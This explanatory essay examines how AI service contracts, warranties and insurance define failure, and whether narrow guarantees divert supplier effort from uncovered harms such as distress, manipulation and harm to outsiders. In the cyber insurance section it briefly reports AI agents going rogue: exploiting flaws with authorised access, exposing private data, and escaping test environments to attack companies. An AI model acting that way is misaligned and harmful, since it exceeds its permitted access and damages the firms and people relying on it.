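# Do contractual failure definitions steer AI developers away from uncovered harms?

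## What does a contract do when it defines failure?

Some contracts for AI systems oblige the supplier to pay or repair when the system fails in a stated way, such as going offline, giving too many wrong answers, or reproducing someone's copyrighted work. The *failure definition* is the wording that sets which events count as failure and how the parties measure them. A *covered failure* is an event that meets the definition and obliges someone to pay or repair. An *uncovered harm* is damage the system causes that no guarantee in the contract covers. A supplier has a limited number of engineers, so promising to pay for outages could lead it to put less work into, say, the advice the system gives to a person in distress. Economists study this kind of choice with the *multitask model*, in which someone divides effort between rewarded and unrewarded tasks.

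Standard terms still rarely promise that an AI system will be accurate. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined 21 documents containing the terms of generative AI services as of November 2025. It found warranty disclaimers throughout and no description of the quality of any service. But Shelkey (2026), a lawyer who negotiates AI deals between businesses, reports in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that more of these deals now include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to fix outputs that fall short, though vendors resist some of these terms.

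### The parts of a failure definition

No contract can list every way a system might fail, and proving a failure in court is expensive. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, treat contract wording as a tradeoff between the cost of drafting and the cost of litigation. A seller can promise a widget that weighs ten pounds, or a widget of merchantable quality. The first promise takes more thought to draft but leaves a court little to decide beyond the weight. The second is quick to write, but a court must later decide which facts about the widget, such as its weight, show quality. Scott and Triantis call such facts *proxies*. On their account, parties fix a proxy in advance when they expect it to stay accurate whatever happens, and use vague wording when the right proxy will depend on events they cannot foresee. They also note that vague terms such as "best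 efforts" are common in commercial contracts, although many theorists had expected parties to avoid them. Parties that define failure narrowly are therefore choosing to do so, since they could have used vaguer terms.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed on 30 June 2026, is a *service level agreement* (SLA), a contract term promising a measured level of service. Its *trigger*, the condition that sets off payment, has the usual parts of an event, a measure and a threshold. The event is a request that returns an error code in the 500s, which servers use to report their own errors. The measure is Google Cloud's own server-side error rate. A minute counts as downtime only if more than 5% of valid requests fail and the trouble lasts at least five consecutive minutes. The threshold is 99.5% uptime in a calendar month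 (95% for some models). In a 30-day month, 99.5% uptime permits 216 minutes of downtime.

The remedy is a credit against future bills. It starts at 10% of the month's charge for the service, rises to 25% when uptime falls below 99%, and reaches its cap of 50% below 95%. The agreement excludes pre-release features, requests that use Google Search to ground their answers, and errors from causes outside Google's reasonable control, among others. Customers lose the credit if they don't submit a claim with log files within 30 days. The agreement makes these credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for a missed target.

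A false or dangerous answer counts as a success under this definition because the server returns no error code. No term in the agreement depends on the content of an answer. The agreement also promises a minimum speed to customers who reserve capacity. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median response must arrive at 60 tokens (fragments of words) per second or faster.

Small differences in how contracts measure failure can decide whether the same errors count as one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for running AI models, promises 99.9% uptime, calculated as the average share of requests that succeed in each five-minute interval. If a steady 4% of requests fail with a 500 code for a whole month and no exclusion applies, AWS's formula gives 96% and the customer gets a 25% credit. Google Cloud's formula gives 100% and no credit, because the error rate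 never passes 5%.

Engineers distinguish the SLA from the *service level objective* (SLO), an internal target that is usually stricter, although Google Cloud's contract uses "SLO" for the promised level itself. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of guidance for reliability engineers, the staff who keep services running, warns that server measurements can miss problems that users experience, and that teams who start from what is easy to measure get less useful targets. It also recommends that all systems track correctness, but says that correctness is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility.

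How much an exclusive-remedy clause excludes depends on its wording and the law that applies. Google Cloud's clause covers only failures to meet the stated targets, while AWS's covers any "unavailability, non-performance, or other failure by us to provide Amazon Bedrock". American sales law sets some limits on these clauses. Under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, a stated remedy is optional unless the parties expressly make it exclusive, and the ordinary remedies become available again if an exclusive one fails "of its essential purpose". Excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but excluding damages for commercial loss is not. These rules concern goods, however, and Law360's *Mass. Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services* notes that in Massachusetts and many other states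 they do not extend to contracts for services. Access to an AI model over the internet looks much more like a service than a good.

### Who promises what to whom

In an SLA, the supplier promises the customer a level of service over time. In a *warranty*, the supplier promises the customer that the product will perform as stated, with repair, replacement or payment if it does not. An *indemnity* is a promise to bear another party's losses from a stated kind of claim. In AI contracts the claim typically comes from a third party, as when a photographer sues the customer over an image that the system produced and the supplier pays. *Insurance* brings in a separate company, which takes a premium and agrees to indemnify against loss, damage or liability from "a contingent or unknown event", in the definition that Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015) reproduces. The insured party may be the customer,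 or a supplier that wants protection against the cost of its own guarantees. The insurer does not build the system, so it can influence the engineering only indirectly, through the price and conditions of cover.

An insurance contract can base payment on the size of the loss or on a trigger event. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (Avanzi, Falden and Steffensen, 2025) compares the two approaches for disaster insurance. If *Y* is the loss from an event and *d* the deductible, ordinary indemnity insurance pays *Y* − *d* whenever the loss exceeds the deductible. Parametric insurance, in its simplest form, pays a fixed sum *k* per event regardless of *Y*, for example when a sensor on a building registers a flood. Parametric cover is quick and cheap to administer because nobody has to assess the damage, but it carries *basis risk*, the chance that the payment does not match the loss.

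SLA credits work like parametric insurance. They depend on minutes of downtime and the monthly bill, so a customer who loses heavily in an outage receives the same percentage as one who loses nothing. Avanzi and colleagues can largely set aside the incentive to tamper with the trigger because householders don't control the weather, but an AI supplier has considerable control over whether its own trigger goes off. The trigger can therefore lead the supplier to improve the product, but it might also distort the supplier's work.

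### Named perils, all risks and implied warranties

Insurers have long defined coverage in two ways. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Home insurance policies* (2025) explains that a *named perils* homeowners policy covers only the events it lists, while an *all-risk* policy covers every event it does not specifically exclude. All-risk policies cost more and still have exclusions, typically termites, floods, earthquakes, and wear and tear. The burden of proof also differs. Under a named perils policy, the policyholder must show that a listed peril caused the loss (Haynes Boone, *A Guide to Business Interruption Insurance for the Energy Industry*). Under an all-risk policy, the policyholder generally need only show that covered property suffered a loss during the policy period, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies (Property Insurance Coverage Law, *Burdens of Proof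 Differ for Named Peril Coverage Versus All Risk Coverage*).

The two forms differ most over harms that nobody thought of when drafting. The victim bears those losses under a named-perils promise, while whoever made the promise bears them under an all-risks one. An uptime guarantee is a named-perils promise with a very short list. Older business insurance that never mentions AI falls somewhere in between. It neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes AI-related losses, which Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call "silent" exposure in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They find that some insurers now name AI perils they will cover and others add exclusions, though their evidence comes from insurers' public statements and not the contracts customers sign.

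Sales law has a similar pair in express and implied warranties. A seller creates an *express warranty* by making a promise, describing the goods or showing a sample that becomes part of the bargain. Under the Maine Legislature's *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*, the seller need not use the word "warranty" or even intend to give one. An *implied warranty* arises without any such statement. The best known, in the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014), requires goods from a regular dealer to be fit for their ordinary purposes. This open-ended standard can cover defects that no one listed, but under the Massachusetts General Court's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, sellers can normally remove it with phrases such as "as is". A seller who disclaims the implied warranties and keeps one or two express ones replaces an open standard with a list.

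European consumer law makes that move harder. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) requires digital services to match the contract and also to have the qualities, including security, that are normal for services of the type and that a consumer may reasonably expect. A trader can fall short of the second requirement only by telling the consumer specifically which quality is affected and getting separate, express acceptance. The directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so it does not cover a company buying an AI system for its business.

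### An invented contract

Suppose a supplier provides an energy company with an AI customer-service agent that answers householders' questions about bills, tariffs and faults. The supplier promises that the agent will be up 99.9% of the time each month and that no more than 2% of answers in an agreed sample will contain a factual error. If it misses either figure, the energy company gets a credit against its fee. Credits are the exclusive remedy for any failure of the service, and the supplier disclaims all other warranties.

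Under the uptime promise, the service can be offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the two companies agree to check 500 answers, ten can be wrong, and an eleventh error triggers the credit. A wrong office opening time counts the same as a wrong instruction about a gas leak. Errors in conversations outside the sample don't count.

Several kinds of harm fall outside the definition:

- A householder who faces disconnection writes in despair, and the agent replies in a way that makes things worse. Unless the reply contains a factual error and lands in the sample, it does not count.
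- The agent steers people towards dearer tariffs by pressure and selective emphasis, using only true statements.
- People who write in imperfect English get shorter and less useful answers than others do, each of them accurate.
- The agent tells an abusive former partner where a customer now lives. The address is correct.

The people hurt in these cases are not parties to the contract. Householders have an agreement with the energy company but not with the supplier, so even when a covered failure harms them, the credit goes to the energy company. They may still have rights under general law through *backstop liability*, which is legal responsibility for harm whether or not the contract's failure definition covers it.

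### Three claims about effort and harm

People who worry about contracts like this one tend to run three claims together. They differ in what would count as evidence.

One possible effect of defining failure in a contract is that the supplier works harder on what the contract covers, such as uptime and factual accuracy, because it has promised to pay for lapses. To test this, a researcher needs to compare the supplier's effort on uptime and accuracy under the guarantee with what it would have been without one.

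Another is *diversion*, a fall in effort on uncovered harms that the guarantee causes. To measure it, a researcher has to compare how much work the supplier does, with and without the guarantee, on distress, manipulation, unequal treatment and harm to outsiders. Comparing the size of the uptime team with that of the team working on manipulation doesn't measure diversion. Suppose the supplier has ten engineers and, without a guarantee, would put four on uptime and accuracy, two on the uncovered harms and four on new features. After it signs the guarantee, the uptime and accuracy group grows to six. If both extra engineers come from new features, there is no diversion. If one comes from new features and one from the uncovered harms, the diversion is one engineer.

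Now suppose a rival that never had anyone working on uncovered harms signs the same contract. It increases its engineers on uptime and accuracy from five to seven, leaving three on features. This is neglect of uncovered harms, possibly serious, but not diversion, because nobody would have worked on them without the guarantee either. An outsider who visits after the signing and sees seven engineers against none may still blame the guarantee. An outsider can also miss diversion that did happen. A growing supplier might keep its two engineers on uncovered harms after signing when it would have hired a third without the guarantee. That is diversion even though nobody moved, because the right comparison is with what the supplier would have done without the guarantee, not with what it did last year.

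The last claim is that people are worse off overall. Testing it requires comparing the total harm to everyone affected, and effort is only a rough guide to that. Diversion could occur and still leave people better off if wrong answers about gas leaks caused most of the harm. Work done to prevent covered failures may also reduce uncovered harms, which is called *spillover*. For example, the staff who check 500 answers for factual errors will sometimes come across a cruel one and report it. People could also be worse off without any diversion if the guarantee persuades the energy company to close its telephone line and send every distressed caller to the agent. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, because the harms that contracts leave out are often ones that nobody has found a good way to count.

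The difference between neglect and diversion matters when deciding whether to change the guarantee. If the guarantee took an engineer away from work on manipulation, removing or rewriting it might bring that engineer back. The rival never employed such an engineer, so removing its guarantee would not reduce the uncovered harms and would give up any gains in uptime and accuracy.

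## Which AI failures do suppliers and insurers promise to pay for?

The invented contract for the energy company covered both uptime and accuracy. In late 2026, a real buyer would often have to get those two promises from different companies. The large model providers pay for outages, copyright claims and, in some cases, slow replies. Promises of accuracy come from vendors of more specialised products, such as a model that scores loan applicants, and insurers often back them.

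### Uptime and speed

AWS and Google Cloud both give credits of 10% and 25% for smaller misses, but below 95% uptime AWS credits the whole month's charge, while Google Cloud credits at most half. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, promises 99.9% uptime and gives a credit of 10% or 25% if it falls short, according to the consultancy Redress Compliance. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* also promises 99.9% uptime, but only enterprise customers can buy it, and they must pay upfront for at least 30 days of capacity. OpenAI is vaguer about speed on its ordinary service, writing in *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* that it "will be publishing SLAs".

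These credits are small compared with what an outage can cost. A company that spends $100,000 a month on Gemini can get at most $50,000 off later bills, even if the outage cost it millions.

The counting rules can shrink a credit further. AWS counts any five-minute interval in which a customer sends no requests as fully available. If every request fails for eight hours, a customer that keeps trying throughout ends a 30-day month with 98.9% uptime and gets a 25% credit. A customer that stops after half an hour and sends nothing until the service recovers ends the month with 99.93% uptime and gets no credit. AWS also excludes problems from software that leads to "repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", so a breakdown of the model itself may not count.

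Suppliers can lower their targets too. The 19 May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promised 99.5% uptime without exceptions for particular models. The 30 June version added a 95% target for some models, which allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

Speed guarantees apply to fewer models and fewer customers. Google Cloud's covers three Gemini 2.5 models, and the median speed must reach the target in 99% of the month's five-minute intervals. Google measures speed from the first token of the visible answer, after any "thinking", so a customer could wait a minute for an answer to begin without any breach. OpenAI's Scale Tier has a similar target of 50 tokens a second for GPT-5.5. The newer GPT-6 Astra has no speed guarantee in Fast mode, a premium service for quicker replies, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode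 FAQ*. For older models, only some enterprise agreements provide credits.

Customers may also struggle to check whether they are owed anything. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked how to measure response times under Fast mode's predecessor. An OpenAI employee replied that the company was working on a dashboard for customers whose contracts included the guarantee.

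### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

For harm other than an outage, a customer must rely on the supplier's general terms, which offer little. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service and its answers "as is" and disclaim any warranty that answers will be accurate or that the service will run without interruption. Customers must also tell their own users to check factual claims. In the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but it does not guarantee accuracy either.

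OpenAI and Anthropic both limit most claims to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and both generally exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in such terms, reports the same limits in OpenAI's version of 1 January 2026. If a customer pays Anthropic $200,000 a year and a faulty model causes it $3 million of direct loss, it can recover at most $200,000. Anthropic's cap also covers negligence and still applies if the customer's remedies "fail of their essential purpose", which under American sales law makes ordinary remedies available again. OpenAI's May 2025 terms lift the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

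Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, and the liability caps do not apply to these indemnities. Google Cloud publishes a list of the services covered by its own indemnity. Customers have no right to indemnity if a user sues over an injury caused by the system's advice.

Sometimes the customer promises to cover the supplier. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, customers indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the applications they build. If a householder sued OpenAI over advice from the energy company's agent, the company that built the agent could have to pay. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) similarly make users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including any purchases the agents make.

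### Insurance for wrong answers

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. Its *aiSure* covers what vendors owe under a performance warranty, and covers companies that use AI for their own losses from its errors. In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling a version to AI vendors, with up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover. It pays for losses from defined performance failures (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic's head of AI underwriting says the cover is about whether outputs are accurate, and leaves outages and data breaches to other policies. Armilla, which arranges insurance through the Lloyd's market in London, offers a comparable warranty (*Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*).

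The signed policies are generally not public, as Leung and colleagues note, but the sellers' descriptions give the main steps:

1. The vendor and the customer agree on a measure and a threshold. Armilla's term for the measure is a "Model Metric", and its example is the share of orders that a purchasing agent places correctly.
2. The insurer studies the model and sets a price. Mosaic's underwriters look at what the model does and how people use its outputs. Armilla's work from a technical review of each system.
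3. The vendor gives the customer a written warranty, and the insurer agrees to cover what the vendor owes under it.
4. Someone measures the model's performance in use. Mosaic settles claims from this data, which spares it a long investigation.
5. If the model misses the threshold, the vendor owes the customer the agreed remedy and the insurer reimburses the vendor.

A remedy can vary with the size of the error. Barker, one of Munich Re's clients, uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers offer as security for loans. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the difference, and Munich Re covers Barker's liability. This payment matches the customer's loss more closely than an uptime credit does.

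Suppose the supplier of the energy company's agent buys an insurance policy. It still promises that no more than 2% of 500 checked answers will contain an error each month, but now owes £1,000 for every error beyond the tenth. The insurer reimburses whatever the supplier owes above £3,000 a month. In March the checkers find 18 errors, so the supplier owes £8,000 and the insurer pays £5,000 of it. In April they find nine errors, so nobody owes anything under the warranty, even though one was advice to a householder to relight a boiler during a gas leak.

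Payments also depend on chance. If the agent's true error rate is 1.5%, well within the promised limit, a random sample of 500 will still contain 11 or more errors about one month in seven, and the supplier will have to pay. If the true rate is 3%, the sample will contain ten or fewer errors about one month in nine, and the supplier will pay nothing even though the agent is worse than promised. A bigger sample would make both mistakes less likely, but it would cost more to check.

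Munich Re states that AI insurance is suited to "high frequency, low severity events", which can add up to a large loss, and contrasts it with policies against catastrophes. Sampling helps explain why. An error that occurs in one answer out of fifty will appear about ten times in a sample of 500. If one conversation in 10,000 goes disastrously wrong, the same sample has only a 5% chance of including such a conversation, which would then count as just one of the ten errors that the warranty allows.

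A threshold can still measure something other than accuracy. In one example from Armilla, the warranty for an assistant used by a bank's financial advisers supported claims that the system resisted jailbreaking (attempts to trick it past its safeguards) and did not disclose sensitive data. Armilla also markets the warranty to vendors whose buyers ask about fairness. A developer can test for each of these harms and set a pass mark.

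Armilla's liability policy, by contrast, covers claims that other people bring against the insured company. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists financial loss from wrong answers, defamation, leaks of private data, damage to other people's property, and mistakes by AI agents, including failure to pass a case to a human. The list does not include injury to people. The policy pays up to $25 million per insured company and $5 million per model. In one of Armilla's illustrations, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, customers sue for the refunds, and the insurance covers the settlement. Such a claim does not depend on a sample, so a single mistake can lead to a payment.

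Several other insurers sell AI cover, including AIUC, which ties its policy to an audit. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found eight products that claim to cover false answers. Of the combinations where an insurer takes a visible position, 53% were claims of cover, 28% were silent exposures and 20% were exclusions. They treat the 53% as an upper limit because they counted any harm named on a sales page as covered.

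### Exclusions in general, professional and cyber policies

Other insurers are removing cover for AI from policies that businesses already hold. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, and many American insurers base their policies on standard forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office. In January 2026 the office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes libel) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover. A third form, CG 35 08, excludes injury and damage under a separate part of the policy for products and completed work.

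A growing number of insurers are filing for state regulators' permission to use these exclusion forms, according to a lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The lawyer expected insurers to adopt the forms soon. But a filing only shows that an insurer may want to use an exclusion, so it isn't yet clear how many businesses have lost cover.

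It is also uncertain how far the exclusions reach. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) describes a broad definition of generative AI that covers models that can create text, images, audio, video or code. Lyons also predicts disputes over the words "arising out of". For example, a ladder company might use a chatbot to draft its safety instructions and miss an error before a customer falls. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the company could blame its editor's carelessness.

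Lyons considers the insurers' worry reasonable. A single badly adjusted AI inspection system could approve an entire defective production run and cause thousands of identical claims, and insurers have few past losses to help them estimate a price.

Professional policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's work, show the same trend. Leung and colleagues report that the insurer W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" AI exclusion in late 2025 for directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary duties. By their count, it removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats. Exclusions for architects, engineers and other design professionals remove cover for 33, and are aimed at specifications, code and drawings that AI produces. Some of this evidence comes from trade press reports, because insurers' filings are not always public.

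Cyber insurance policies are usually written for security events, such as an outsider breaking in or an employee stealing data. An AI agent can do the same damage with access that the company gave it. In an example from Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the systems and exposes private data. No hacker is involved, and the agent's access may be authorised at the start. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed similar real events, in which their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction.

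MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI, not adding exclusions. QBE still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, but that leaves unclear whether it covers losses when no such incident follows. Some executives are discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure hits many companies at once. If an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event.

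### Who pays for which harm

In the table, "supplier terms" means the model providers' SLAs and commercial terms. "Performance cover" means a warranty with a threshold and the insurance that backs it, and "AI liability" means the liability cover that Armilla and Munich Re advertise. "Older policies" are general liability, professional, media, employment and cyber insurance. "Excluded" marks harms that the wording or the seller specifically rules out. Disclaimers and liability caps in the supplier terms also limit recovery for harms marked "not mentioned".

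| Harm | Supplier terms | Performance cover | AI liability | Older policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service goes offline | Covered by credits for some customers | Excluded by Mosaic | Not mentioned | Covered by cyber policies after a security event |
| Replies are slow | Covered for some models and customers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Wrong answers cost someone money | Excluded | Covered if the model misses the threshold | Covered | Excluded by some professional policies, unclear in others |
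| Someone claims copyright infringement | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered | Unclear |
| People face discrimination | Not mentioned | Covered if there is a threshold for it | Covered | Unclear |
| An answer reveals private data | Not mentioned | Covered if there is a threshold for it | Covered | Unclear |
| Someone suffers bodily injury | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded where a general liability policy includes CG 40 47 |
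| A reply harms a person in distress | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Unclear | Unclear |
| The system manipulates users with true statements | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| An agent causes loss with no hacker | Excluded for Dots | Not mentioned | Covered | Unclear, with cyber wording under review |
| One model's failure hits many firms | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Unclear, with cyber exclusions under discussion |

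The entry for a person in distress is "unclear" under AI liability because Munich Re lists harmful content as an AI risk but does not say that aiSure pays for it.

Distress and manipulation probably go uncovered mostly because they are hard to measure. A checker can compare a tariff with the price list, but two checkers may disagree about whether a sales conversation was manipulative, and a customer who was steered into a worse deal may never complain. Leung and colleagues judge discrimination insurable but find its frequency and cost somewhat hard to estimate, and they would expect controls on the system first.

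When one model fails for many firms, the main obstacle to insurance is the possible size of the loss. Insurers can pay one large claim because most of their other customers don't claim at the same time. If thousands of companies rely on the same model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across the whole group. Insurers exclude bodily injury from general liability policies out of a similar fear, not because the harm is hard to measure. A broken leg is easy to verify, though there is little data on how often AI will cause one.

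The largest gap in the supplier terms concerns people outside the contract. The copyright indemnities show that suppliers can choose to cover outsiders' claims, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers equivalent cover when the system injures a user, even if the injury is small and easy to prove. Liability insurance covers more, but it pays only when the injured person has a legal claim against the insured company.

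Some harms go uncovered for more than one reason. When a despairing householder gets a cruel reply from an AI, the harm is hard to measure, and the householder is not a party to the supplier's contract. A good test for cruel replies would solve only the measurement problem.

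## When should a narrow guarantee draw effort away from other harms?

A supplier that owes credits for outages and nothing for cruel replies has a reason to work harder on outages. In the multitask model, whether it also does less about cruel replies depends mostly on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people, money and time, or help each other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the model to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters argued that teachers would work harder, while critics replied that they would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the skills on the test. A model with only one task can't represent the critics' worry because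 it includes no other task for the teacher to neglect.

### Two kinds of effort

Suppose the supplier puts effort *e*₁ into preventing covered failures and *e*₂ into preventing uncovered harms. A simple formula for the cost of this effort is

½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *k*·*e*₁·*e*₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the two kinds of work affect each other's cost. If *k* is positive, more work on covered failures raises the cost of extra work on uncovered harms, and economists call the tasks substitutes. If *k* is negative, it lowers that cost, and they call the tasks complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the same definitions.

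Each unit of *e*₁ earns the supplier *b*, which includes the credits it avoids paying and the customers it keeps. A guarantee raises *b*. Each unit of *e*₂ earns *s*, which comes from reputation, conscience and backstop liability. The supplier therefore chooses its effort to maximise

*b*·*e*₁ + *s*·*e*₂ − ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) − *k*·*e*₁·*e*₂

It expands each kind of work until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives two equations:

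*b* = *e*₁ + *k*·*e*₂

*s* = *e*₂ + *k*·*e*₁

Replacing *e*₁ in the lower equation with *b* − *k*·*e*₂ and rearranging gives

*e*₂ = (*s* − *k*·*b*) / (1 − *k*²)

By the same steps, *e*₁ = (*b* − *k*·*s*) / (1 − *k*²). Effort can't be negative, so a negative result for *e*₂ means the supplier does nothing about uncovered harms.

Let *s* be 0.5. Suppose *b* is also 0.5 before the guarantee, because customers leave after outages, and 0.8 afterwards. The table gives *e*₂ for these values and for a stronger guarantee. The units are arbitrary, so only the changes along each row matter.

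| How the work interacts | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It competes (*k* = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0 |
| No effect (*k* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It helps (*k* = −0.5) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.33 |

When work on the covered harm competes with work on uncovered harms, the guarantee cuts effort on uncovered harms by more than half. The reward for that effort stays the same, but its cost rises because *e*₁ grows from 0.33 to 0.73. At the old level of *e*₂, the next unit still earns 0.50 but now costs 0.70 instead of 0.50, so the supplier cuts back. When work on the covered harm helps work on the others, the same guarantee produces spillover and *e*₂ rises.

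For each unit of covered work that the guarantee adds, uncovered work falls by *k* units. The supplier in the earlier example added two engineers to uptime and accuracy and took one of them from work on uncovered harms, so it behaved as if *k* were 0.5. If it had taken both from new features, it would have behaved as if *k* were zero.

The formula also implies that a guarantee diverts no effort from uncovered harms if the supplier was already neglecting them. If *s* is only 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, effort on uncovered harms falls to zero when *b* reaches 0.4. A supplier whose *b* was already 0.5 was doing nothing about those harms before it signed the guarantee, so raising *b* to 0.8 diverts no effort from them.

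### Why a customer might not want a strong guarantee

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the customer has a reason to limit the payment rate for covered work, accepting weaker effort on uptime to protect the work it can't measure. Suppose the customer gains *B*₁ from each unit of covered work and *B*₂ from each unit of uncovered work. If neither side minds risk and both kinds of work continue, the best payment rate for the two parties together is *B*₁ − *k*·*B*₂. With both gains equal to 1 and *k* at 0.5, that rate is 0.5. Random error in the measure lowers the best rate further if the supplier dislikes risk. The supplier might dislike it when, for example, a sample of 500 answers makes it pay in about one month in seven despite meeting its target.

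Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why homeowners seldom include a penalty for finishing late in remodelling contracts, even though delays are common and disruptive, while commercial builders often face one. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. In their model of a home contractor, the contractor's cost depends only on total effort, so time spent on speed and on careful work are perfect substitutes. Any reward for speed then drives careful work to zero. With a fixed fee, the contractor still does some careful work, and the homeowner is better off.

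Unlike the homeowner, an energy company that buys an AI agent may lose nothing when the agent sends a cruel reply. If the harm falls entirely on the householder, *B*₂ is zero for the company, and the payment rate that suits the company and its supplier rises from 0.5 to 1. Neither then loses anything when *e*₂ falls. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about harms to outsiders than about poor service that the customer will notice, even if both are equally hard to measure.

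### What sets *k* in engineering

*k* is higher when headcount is fixed. If the supplier can't hire, moving an engineer to outages leaves other work undone, though that may be a new feature rather than work on another harm. If the supplier can hire, perhaps with revenue from customers who wanted a guarantee, *k* can fall towards zero. But hiring takes months, so the same guarantee might divert effort in its first quarter and not a year later.

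Deadlines have a similar effect. In the week before a release, each extra day of accuracy testing leaves one less day to test for manipulation. A supplier that can postpone the release faces a lower *k* because it has time for both.

Shared tools lower *k*, sometimes below zero. To check 500 answers a month, the supplier of the energy company's agent needs software that stores conversations and shows them to reviewers. Once the software exists, reviewers can also flag cruelty or a leaked address with little extra work. Building it might take engineers away from other safety work, so *k* can be positive during construction and negative afterwards. *k* can also differ between harms. Reviewers who check facts are likely to notice a leaked address, but they may miss a pattern of steering people to more expensive tariffs, which only appears across many conversations.

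Giving the work to different people can reduce the conflict. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. An AI supplier could separate its uptime team from the team that works on distress and manipulation, so that nobody is tempted to leave a harder problem for an uptime bonus. But the company, not its engineers, pays the credits, and its managers still decide how many people each team gets and who may use the computers for testing. So *k* can be zero for each engineer and positive for the company.

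Reducing a covered harm can sometimes make an uncovered one worse, even if no engineers are reassigned. For example, a supplier can reduce factual errors by making the agent refuse any question it classifies as unclear, but people who write in imperfect English would then get fewer answers. A researcher who counted only staff hours would miss this harm.

### Measures that diverge from harm

The model so far treats covered work as worth doing. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that base payment on something other than what the payer wants. Such contracts generally fail to give the best incentives, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. How well they work depends on how the measure relates to the payer's real objective.

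The accuracy promise to the energy company has this problem because it counts all errors equally. Suppose a typical sample contains 16 errors. Six come from an out-of-date list of office hours, which an engineer can replace in a day. One comes from bad advice about gas leaks, which would take a month to correct. Replacing the list brings the count down to ten, and the supplier owes nothing. It then has no contractual reason to spend a month correcting the gas leak advice, although the energy company would much prefer that fix.

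This distortion occurs within covered work and can occur even when *k* is not positive. It also weakens the inference that extra effort reduces harm. A guarantee can greatly improve measured accuracy while hardly improving safety, in which case diverting even a little effort from other harms could leave people worse off.

### Cost-cutting that breaks no promise

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) consider contractors that run services such as prisons. A contractor can put effort into improving quality or cutting costs, and cost cuts, such as hiring cheaper guards, usually lower quality. The contract is too vague for either change to breach it.

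A contractor weighs its savings against the cost of achieving them, but ignores any loss of quality. Suppose an AI supplier can save £50,000 by replacing the people who review distressing conversations with an automatic filter. Setting up the filter costs £30,000 in engineers' time, and the worse reviewing does £30,000 of harm to householders. Because no term in the contract covers reviewers, the supplier makes the change and gains £20,000, even though the overall result is a £10,000 loss.

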